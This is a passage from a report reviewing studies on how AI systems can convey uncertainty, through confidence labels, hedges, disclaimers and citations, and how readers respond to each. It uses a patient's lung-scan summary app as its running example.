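An obvious remedy is to print the number next to the word. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a test of this with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Some people had the IPCC's scale in a separate table, while others saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table shows how often their estimates fitted the scale:

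| Word | IPCC's meaning | Scale in a separate table | Number beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 16.1% | 31.8% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 36.6% | 43.1% |
| Likely | above 66% | 37.6% | 47.6% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 19.0% | 36.7% |

The numbers helped with every word, but most estimates still did not fit the scale. This may be partly because the scale's ranges overlap. For example, an event with a probability of 95 percent is both "likely" and "very likely".

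Wintle and colleagues used a US intelligence scale that gives each phrase a non-overlapping range with both ends stated, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely". They measured how much each reader's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. If a reader gives 1 to 15 percent for "very unlikely" and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the two ranges together cover 19 points and share 10, an overlap of 53 percent.

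| Where readers could find the numbers | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appears under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people with the link or the pop-up box used it at all, and those who opened the table did so for about two of the eight sentences. If a developer explains the meaning of "high" on a help page, many patients will therefore probably never see the explanation.

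Even when people could see the numbers, they placed almost one in five of their best estimates outside the official range. Some apparently kept using their own meaning of the word. Budescu therefore recommends changing the scale as well, so that each word covers the range most people already give it. When he and his colleagues rescored British and Australian answers against a scale based on Americans' everyday use of the words, about 40 percent of the answers fitted it, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's scale.

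### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some developers may leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting the text. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In one, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

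On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop for the range could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled four experiments, the range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it, while the sentence lowered both. In a fifth experiment, on the live BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on readers' trust.

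In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read a text giving the share of people in their seventies who would need hospital care if they caught COVID-19. Including a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and including a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26.

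Some loss of trust is reasonable. As van der Bles and colleagues point out, someone who had never thought that a statistic might be inaccurate should trust it a little less after learning that it might be. The vague sentence is a poor way to lower trust because readers can't tell from it how much less to trust the figure.

A range does not fully solve this either. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the size of the range, and readers found the figure about equally uncertain each time, probably because they did not know what counts as a wide range for unemployment. Similarly, a patient who sees "85% confident" for the first time does not know whether 85 is high or low for that app.

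When the researchers added only a common qualifier such as "estimated" or "around" to a figure, readers found it no more uncertain than before. "Estimated time until the next scan: 12 months" would therefore be a weak warning that the model had guessed.

These experiments concerned official statistics, where a range shows how far off a figure might be. In the lung summary, "6 to 12 months" is instead the period in which the radiologist wants the scan. If the app also used a range of months to show its own doubt about the date, patients could easily confuse the two.

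### Readers' confidence and the model's own

Most AI-generated answers don't include a confidence figure, so readers have to judge them by their wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers do this. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers recorded each model's confidence from its token probabilities, but showed people only the answer and the model's explanation. In the two main experiments, 301 people each rated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right.

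The table compares the models' confidence with the readers'. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
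| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities contained much more information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed little of it to readers. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at spotting wrong answers about it.

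Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how confident the model was. Readers' confidence closely followed these words. It was also higher for long explanations than for short ones, which for GPT-3.5 had medians of 115 and 34 words. Yet readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (0.57).

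To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence (last column of the table). Matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap in AUROC, but it did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate.

The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. But the choice of cutoffs does not explain all of it, since the average AUROC for GPT-3.5 across all the cutoffs they tried was 0.65, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations. Readers might also follow the wording more closely in an app where it always matched the model's confidence.

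The size of the calibration gap depends on how hard the questions are. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models had low confidence in, so GPT-4o answered only 63 percent of its questions correctly, compared with 85 percent in a larger sample of the same trivia. With easier questions, readers who trust nearly every answer would be wrong less often.

The cutoffs also show why a phrase like "I am sure" should come with a number. For GPT-4o, the best rule was to use "I am sure" whenever the model's confidence was above 60 percent. GPT-4o tended to be underconfident, so its answers were right more often than its confidence implied, but few readers would guess that "I am sure" could mean confidence just above 60 percent.

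### Four readings of "85% confident"

Adding a number helps only if readers know what the number measures. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the University of Copenhagen and Meta interviewed eight Americans who used AI at least weekly. They showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine, with labels such as "85%" or "high confidence". The interviewees all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure meant. Applied to the lung summary, their interpretations would lead to very different conclusions:

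| What the reader thinks "85% confident" means | What the patient would conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | The summary has a 15 percent chance of being wrong |
| The share of the text that is accurate | About one statement in seven is wrong |
| The share of the text that comes from the source | Most of the summary is in the radiologist's report, and the rest comes from somewhere else |
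| A sign that the AI has already checked its answer | There is no need to look at the report |

Several people switched between these meanings during a single interview. The last one is the most dangerous, because readers take a warning as a reason not to check. One interviewee said, "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nobody had explained how the chatbot arrived at them. There were eight interviewees, all aged 16 to 29, so the interviews show possible misreadings but not how common each is.

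Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 94.7 percent said they sometimes verify a chatbot's answers, 3.9 percent said they never do, and 1.4 percent said they always do. They mostly looked for more information online, read the sources the chatbot gave, or checked what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods, yet 79 percent thought it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice. People may want a confidence rating without thinking to ask for one, so an app that can produce a reliable one should display it automatically. The survey relied on self-reports, and people may be less careful than they say.

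### A label can matter as much as the truth

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 regular AI users in the US. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a physics problem, houseplant care or the dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave the maximum daily dose as 7,400 milligrams instead of 2,400.

Some people saw only the answer. The others also saw a "high" or "low" confidence label in one of two designs, a percentage (85 or 30), icons for the sources, or the icons together with confident or hesitant wording. They rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5:

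| | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.78 |
| Incorrect answers | 3.63 |
| Answers with a high-confidence signal | 3.77 |
| Answers with a low-confidence signal | 3.62 |

Readers barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Whether an answer was correct changed their ratings by 0.15 points, and so did the confidence signal, even though the researchers had put both high and low signals on right and wrong answers. A confidence label that does not reflect accuracy would therefore be about as persuasive as the evidence in the answer.

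The type of indicator explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in accuracy ratings. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with a "high" or "low" label than with a percentage, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. People were more sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

These effects may be small partly because participants looked at a single screenshot about someone else's question and had nothing to decide. A patient with a spot on the lung has more reason to study the "how sure" field, and may also see the same app's labels many times.

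### Confident errors and cautious labels

After the first ratings, Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust.

Warren and colleagues report that trust fell more after a confident error than after a hesitant answer that turned out to be correct. Similarly, interviewees had found a correct answer with a low-confidence label confusing but acceptable, while one said of a confident error, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." The researchers conclude that cautious labels may be preferable.

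The experiment supports this only weakly. A confident error differs from a hesitant correct answer in both confidence and correctness, and most of the difference in trust comes from correctness. The extra loss of trust when a wrong answer was stated confidently was statistically detectable but accounted for only about 0.1 percent of the variation. Readers who saw a high-confidence signal had probably also started with more trust, so they had more to lose.

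Keeping users' trust after an error also matters more to the company than to the patient, who needs to know whether to open the report. Suppose the app can tell that 80 of 100 lung summaries are each 98 percent likely to give the right scan date, while the other 20 are each only 60 percent likely to. About ten of the 100 dates will be wrong, eight of them in the group of 20. If the app marks only those 20 summaries "low", patients who check them will find an error in two out of five. If it marks all 100 "low" to be safe, they will find an error in about one in ten, and many will learn to ignore the label.

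Caution makes more sense when the developer has too little data to know whether a group of summaries deserves "high" or "medium". Choosing "medium" then avoids the risk of overstating how reliable the summaries are. The developer should still mark a summary "high" when test results support it.

### Giving the "how sure" field one meaning

"How sure: high" leaves the lung patient to guess what the app is sure about. To rule out the misreadings that Warren and colleagues found, the developer has to specify four things:

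| What the patient needs to know | Wording for the lung summary |
|---|---|
| Which statement the label covers | The date of the next scan |
| What would make that statement right | It matches the radiologist's report |
| How often such statements are right | 91 to 99 times in 100 |
| Whether anyone has checked this one | Nobody has checked it |

The numbers in the third row assume that the developer checked 100 past summaries with this label against the original reports and found the right date in 97. With only 100 summaries, the true rate could plausibly be from about 91 to 99 percent. Printing both ends of the range avoids the open-ended "above 90 percent" that confused readers of the IPCC's scale.

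On the patient's screen, the field could read, "The date of your next scan very likely matches your radiologist's report (91 to 99 times in 100). Nobody has checked this summary." The numbers appear beside the words because few people open a separate explanation. The label is short because extra length made people in Steyvers and colleagues' study more confident but did not improve their judgment.

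This label covers only the copying of the date, so the app still needs a separate field for the radiologist's doubt about the spot. If the report describes the spot as "probably benign", the app should not turn that into "80 percent", because the radiologist gave no number and may have meant something different. The app could suggest that the patient ask the clinic what "probably" means in their case.

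The developer uses the escape value "insufficient evidence" to mean that the report gives no date, but a patient could also take it to mean that the doctors have too little evidence to say what the spot is. The wording "The report does not give a date" avoids this.

Warren and colleagues suggest explaining to users what a confidence score represents, but they did not test such an explanation. A developer could test one by asking patients, in a multiple-choice question, which of the four readings of "85% confident" fits the new label. The developer should look especially at how many choose "the AI has already checked this", since those patients have the least reason to open the report.

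## Do uncertainty statements and disclaimers change what readers do?

A patient can understand a "how sure" field and still not act on it. To find out whether such statements change behaviour, researchers have to let people make decisions with and without them, and record what people accept and what they check. Warren and colleagues' readers only rated answers, so their ratings can't show whether the statements change what readers do.

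### Answers that begin with "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 adults in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. One of four groups worked without AI. The other three saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. All participants could look things up.

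One group with AI saw only unhedged answers. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

| | No AI | Plain answers | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
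|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges lowered readers' agreement with the AI by 6.1 points and raised their accuracy by 8.9. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by so little that the changes could be due to chance.

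First-person hedges removed a little less than half of the extra errors that the AI caused, so much of the over-reliance remained. People accepted 67.0 percent of the AI's wrong answers when it did not hedge and 52.2 percent when it used first-person hedges. Without AI, people arrived at the same wrong answers 35.3 percent of the time.

The randomly placed hedges probably helped by getting some people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34.1 percent of hedged answers and 23.0 percent of unhedged ones. One wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google." Someone who searches can keep a right answer and drop a wrong one, which would explain why acceptance of right answers did not fall.

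The advantage of the first-person wording came mostly from answers without a hedge. When a wrong answer carried a hedge, people got 52.0 percent of the questions right with the first-person wording and 48.0 percent with the impersonal one. When a wrong answer had no hedge, they got 43.6 percent right with the first-person wording and 32.8 percent with the impersonal one, which was no better than the group that saw only plain answers. The first-person "I'm not sure" seems to have made people warier of the whole system.

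Participants' explanations fit this. Among those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7 percent attributed the uncertainty to the system's own limits, compared with 7.4 percent of those who saw impersonal ones. Readers of impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future, which a company might see as a drawback. Kim and colleagues did not plan in advance to analyze right and wrong answers separately, and each group with AI had only about 100 people, so the finer comparisons are tentative.

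People did slightly better without AI than with any version of it, because this AI was wrong half the time. With an AI that is right a share *a* of the time, and if people reacted in the same way, the percentages of correct answers would be:

- without AI: 77.9*a* + 64.7(1 − *a*)
- with plain answers: 88.5*a* + 33.0(1 − *a*)
- with first-person hedges: 90.2*a* + 47.8(1 − *a*)

Plain answers are better than having no AI once *a* exceeds about 0.75, and hedged answers from about 0.58. Hedging therefore makes a mediocre system safer to use, at least for people who have the time and means to check the answers.

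### Scores for an answer, a step or a word

A hedge at the start of an answer leaves the reader to work out which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether marking uncertainty more precisely would help. They recruited 192 people in the US, nearly all with a university degree and none working in medicine. Each participant received eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web in a panel on the same screen.

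A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw one of these displays:

- **Whole answer.** A bar showed a single percentage, which the model had stated itself.
- **Each step.** A diagram linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The model stated these scores too, and software then adjusted them.
- **Each word.** Red shading marked words to which the model had given a low probability. Readers could point at a word to see its score.

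| | No scores | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. The word-level marks raised agreement with the AI by 5.6 points. The rise was about the same for right and wrong answers, so readers accepted more answers without getting better at telling which were right. They may have assumed that unshaded words had been checked, although a false statement in predictable wording may have little red in it. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

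The step-by-step diagram instead reduced checking. People with the diagram clicked a link for 31.8 percent of questions and searched the web for 24.7 percent, compared with 55.7 percent and 34.2 percent for people without scores. They checked less even though they were also less confident in their own answers, apparently because studying the diagram felt like a check in itself. One participant did not verify because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information".

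The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues estimated an overall click rate of 31.8 percent for the diagram group, but their separate estimates for right and wrong answers were 11.8 and 20.4 percent, which can't average to 31.8. The overall and separate estimates come from different statistical models, and both probably differ considerably from a simple count of clicks.

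The study also can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because each level had its own way of estimating uncertainty and its own display. The diagram, for instance, contained arguments against the AI's answer, which the other groups did not see. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since in practice each level calls for different methods. But to test whether scores for single steps discourage checking, a developer would need to show some readers a score for the whole answer and others a score for each step, using the same kind of score and bar for both.

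These participants also over-relied on AI less to begin with than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so there was less for the scores to correct. Even without scores, they accepted only about half of the wrong answers, and many explained that they already knew AI makes mistakes. The scores were often too high on wrong answers, a flaw the researchers deliberately kept because current models have it too. Better-calibrated scores might have helped more.

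The lung summary could have the same problem as the diagram. If the developer puts a confidence score beside every field, the patient may read the scores instead of the radiologist's report. The developer could detect this by recording how many patients open the report, but not by asking them whether the scores are helpful.

### Traffic lights on diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that an AI's mistakes can also mislead doctors. In June 2026 they published a trial of a possible remedy, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors trained to use language models worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

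Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a coloured light for the case in front of them. According to the trial's registration, the percentage is the average confidence of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) in the recommendation. It sets the colour as follows:

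- Red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests.
- Orange if it is above that accuracy but below 100 percent.
- Green only if it is 100 percent.

Suppose ChatGPT gets 80 percent right on the tests. If the three models rate a recommendation at 90, 70 and 65 percent, the average is 75 and the light is red. Ratings of 95, 90 and 85 average 90 and would make it orange.

Doctors with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike Kim and colleagues' random hedges, the signals could show doctors which recommendations to doubt. But the errors may have been easier than usual for the rating models to detect, because an error that a researcher inserts into a sound recommendation can stand out more than a model's own mistake. GPT-5.1 also rated advice from a system made by the same company, so the three ratings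 were not fully independent.

The trial's abstract gives one score for all six cases and doesn't separate the three with sound advice from the three with flawed advice. If the signals made no difference on the sound cases, the gain on the flawed ones would be about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 4.8 on the sound ones would produce the same average. The difference matters to a hospital because in most real use far more than half of the recommendations will be sound, so even a small loss on those could outweigh a large gain on the rest.

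The trial also tested the accuracy reminder and the lights together. The reminder is the same for every case and costs almost nothing, while the lights require three more requests to language models per recommendation. Finding out whether a hospital needs both would require another group of doctors who saw only the reminder.

A red light may help a patient less than a doctor, because a doctor can go back to the symptoms and reconsider the diagnosis, while a patient can only look for the right answer elsewhere. A signal on the lung summary should therefore come with the page of the report to check or the clinic's phone number.

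### The same phrase from a different chatbot

How far people rely on a phrase such as "I'm pretty sure" also depends on what surrounds it. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with the quiz that Wang and Hu tried to repeat with simulated readers. People saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer. Using a right reply earned points, using a wrong one lost points, and looking up the answer scored zero. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

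In one experiment, the same people played 30 geography questions with each of two AIs. Both used moderately confident phrases for 20 questions. For the other ten, one AI used very confident phrases and the other used hesitant ones. The table shows how often people used the reply:

| Type of phrase | Usually confident AI | Usually hesitant AI |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident, e.g. "I'm certain it's" | 95.2% | not used |
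| Moderately confident, e.g. "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Hesitant, e.g. "It could be" | not used | 9.6% |

People relied more on a moderately confident phrase when it came from the hesitant AI, even though they considered that AI less competent. "I'm pretty sure" sounds reassuring next to "It could be" but like a warning next to "I'm certain". The average difference was only five points, but it was 20 for "I'm pretty sure it's".

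Reliance also varied by subject. People used moderately confident replies for 58.5 percent of college maths questions and 49.6 percent of law questions. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculating. Friendly openings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the AI seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than two points on average. Reliance differed by 30 percent between people who thought the AI more competent and those who thought it less so, but this is a correlation. People already inclined to rely on the AI may have rated it higher.

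Participants never saw the AI's actual answers, so they had to judge almost entirely by the wording. Patients reading a full lung summary would have other clues, so a single phrase would probably matter less. The experiment also measured how often people relied on the AI, but not whether they relied on the right replies.

Still, the result is a reason not to hedge everything. If an app puts "possibly" in every line to be safe, its users may come to read "probably" as a strong assurance. A developer who checks each phrase separately, by measuring how often the answers it accompanies are right, would not notice this because the change is in how readers interpret the phrase.

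### General disclaimers

A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", can't show readers which answers are wrong, but it might make them more cautious overall. Some research suggests that stating a model's limits can lower trust. In a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues, cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, disclaimers about what the model could not do reduced over-trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a longer explanation does more than the usual disclaimer. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people, one group saw only a generic disclaimer. The others first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, either in general or specific to health, and half of them also read why the risks arise. Everyone then went through the same five prepared conversations with a chatbot, on topics such as diabetes and loneliness.

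The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific cards lowered it further. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the disclaimer group would trust AI more than a randomly chosen reader of the cards about 62 times in 100. The shift is noticeable, but the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the cards did not, on average, make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Among people who knew more about AI, those who had read the cards felt surer about such decisions than those who had not, but among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking, those who had read the cards felt less sure.

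Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad. In the group with only the disclaimer, people who understood language models less well trusted them more and felt more confident about when to rely on them, and some of that confidence was probably misplaced. Zhou, Tu and colleagues didn't test whether people made good decisions, so the study can't show who became a better judge and who only became more worried.

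The effect would also be hard to reproduce in an ordinary app. Each card stayed on the screen for at least five seconds, and participants had to rate its importance and write a short comment on each set, which few patients would do before reading about their lungs. The cards also made little difference when people wanted emotional companionship, for which participants preferred a chatbot to a web search whether or not they had read about the risks.

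### Why repeated warnings lose their force

People who see the same warning many times tend to stop noticing it, an effect called habituation. They also have a good reason to ignore it. If 5 percent of answers are wrong and every answer has a warning, someone who checks every answer will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and each check that finds nothing makes them less likely to check again.

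In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) looked for signs of habituation by showing 52 people about ten short texts each on finance, health or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position made no reliable difference to how much participants felt it had influenced them. But this measure is doubtful, because they reported almost as much influence when there was no disclaimer (3.12 out of 5) as when there was one in small print (3.23) or in a banner (3.26). They seem to have answered without checking whether they had seen a disclaimer.

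One participant trusted the AI more because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. Disclaimers may have this effect, and some of Kim and colleagues' participants also took hedges as a sign of thoughtfulness. But the evidence falls well short of the study's subtitle, which claims that disclaimers "create overconfidence". Ten texts in one sitting are also too few to show habituation. A proper test would follow the same users for weeks and record how often they open a source or search elsewhere as the warning becomes familiar.

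### Medical disclaimers have become rare

While researchers were studying disclaimers, models largely stopped producing them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 common medical questions, three times each, between February and April 2025. They counted a disclaimer if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

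| Year of the model's release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The trend is clear, but disclaimer rates varied widely by model and subject. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2 percent of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7 percent of its answers on mental health but only 0.3 percent of those on the safety of medicines. None of the four models from 2025 added a disclaimer to answers about test results, which is the lung patient's situation.

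The researchers also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report in the abstract that disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025, but the second number is probably a mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. The four 2025 models together average about 10 percent, which is still a decline from 2023.

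The decline may be less alarming than the count makes it look. Sharma and colleagues did not treat advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so they would have excluded "Ask your clinic when your next scan is due", although it is more useful to a patient than "I am an AI". They also tested the models through the interface for programmers, which leaves out any fixed warning that a company shows in its own app. The models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a newer count.

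More accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers with medical images. Sharma and colleagues see a danger in this, because even an accurate model can't replace a doctor. They recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, worded to suit the seriousness of the case. Some models already gave disclaimers more often in serious cases. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added one to 52 percent of the mammograms most suggestive of cancer, compared with 34 percent of mammograms overall. But the seriousness of a case doesn't show how likely the model is to be wrong. A model can be right about an obvious tumour and wrong about a faint spot, and a warning based on seriousness would then be stronger for the correct answer than for the wrong one.

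### The cost of warning about everything

In the earlier example, 80 percent of the summaries were correct, so a uniform warning made patients reject four right summaries for every wrong one they avoided. Suppose instead that an AI is right 95 percent of the time, and a general warning makes readers reject ten more answers in every hundred, regardless of quality. On average, they will reject 9.5 right answers to avoid 0.5 wrong ones. The warning does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

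The ratio depends on the model's accuracy, *a*, and equals *a* ÷ (1 − *a*):

| Answers that are right | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers avoided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 4 to 1 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 19 to 1 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99 to 1 |

Blanket caution therefore does more harm as models improve. This also limits what one can conclude from experiments in which half of the answers are wrong. A warning that makes people reject answers at random does no net harm in such an experiment, but it would do considerable harm if 95 percent of the answers were correct.

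A ratio of 19 to 1 is still worth accepting for some decisions, because missing a cancer can easily be 19 times as bad as making an unnecessary phone call. But if the warning leads a patient to ignore a correct summary and skip the scan, rejecting the right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, and the warning makes things worse.

The outcome depends on what people do after they hesitate. If they check, they get the right answer whether or not the AI was correct, and lose only some time. At 95 percent accuracy, they need 20 checks on average to find one error, assuming a check always reveals it. Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges seem to have led people to check, since they accepted fewer wrong answers but no fewer right ones.

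Readers can find errors with far fewer checks if the mark appears more often on summaries that contain them. In the earlier example, the app marked 20 of 100 summaries "low", and 8 of those 20 had a wrong date. But about two of the other 80 also had a wrong date, and patients may assume that summaries without the mark are correct. The developer should measure how often people check unmarked summaries before and after introducing the mark.

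Where the developer has no reliable signal of this kind, a general warning can at least tell readers what to do. Zhou, Tu and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers, which found that messages appealing to fear worked better when they also explained how to respond. On the lung summary, "AI can make mistakes" could become "Before you book, compare this date with the one in your radiologist's report", with a button that opens the report at the right line. Every patient would still see the same warning, but the check would take only a few seconds and wouldn't require them to reject anything.

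## Do sources and explanations help readers catch errors?

A button that opens the radiologist's report lets the patient check the summary against it. Many AI answers refer to a source but don't give readers a way to check it. For example, an app might tell a patient, "Guidelines recommend a repeat scan in 12 months," without linking to the guideline or quoting the relevant line. With either one, a patient who doubted the date could compare the answer with the guideline.

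Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, call the bare mention of a guideline a "verification signifier" and a link to it "material verification support". A bare mention can raise trust because people tend to assume that someone who cites a guideline has read it. But it doesn't make the claim easier to check, and it may make checking seem unnecessary.

### Claims of authority in real conversations

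Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had made public, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to share theirs. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

Of these answers, 31.9 percent invoked research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33 percent contained a written web address. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

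These figures probably overstate the gap. Software detected the appeals to authority by their wording, and in a small sample only about two-thirds of the passages it flagged were genuine. Correcting for that lowers the 31.9 percent to about 21 percent, still 16 times the share with an address. The collections had also lost some sources. In the records from Perplexity, an AI search engine, 39.8 percent of answers with citation-like wording had no source attached, though users may have seen one on screen.

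Users questioned or disputed 28.7 percent of the checkable answers. Biswas and Lin distinguish "checking", such as asking for a source, from "challenging", such as offering a correction. Uncertain wording in answers was associated slightly more with checking than with challenging. The relative difference was only 6 percent overall, but 26 percent in conversations about technical problems.

Readers checked and challenged chatbots' answers more often when the answers appealed to authority, so such appeals evidently don't stop readers from questioning them. But chatbots may appeal to authority most often on disputed topics, where people would ask more questions anyway.

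Transcripts can't show whether anyone clicked a link, searched elsewhere or phoned a clinic. A patient who checks the scan date in the answer against the original report, finds that it matches and moves on to another question would count as "accepting" the answer. Asking "Are you sure?" and believing the reply would count as "checking", even if the patient saw no outside evidence. The 28.7 percent therefore measures how often people voice doubts to the chatbot, and the share who verify answers could be higher or lower.

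### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation can also be false or irrelevant. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions invented by an AI system. A real source can also mislead readers if it doesn't contain what the answer attributes to it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2023 audit in which Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences generated by AI search engines. Those systems are several generations old, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones.

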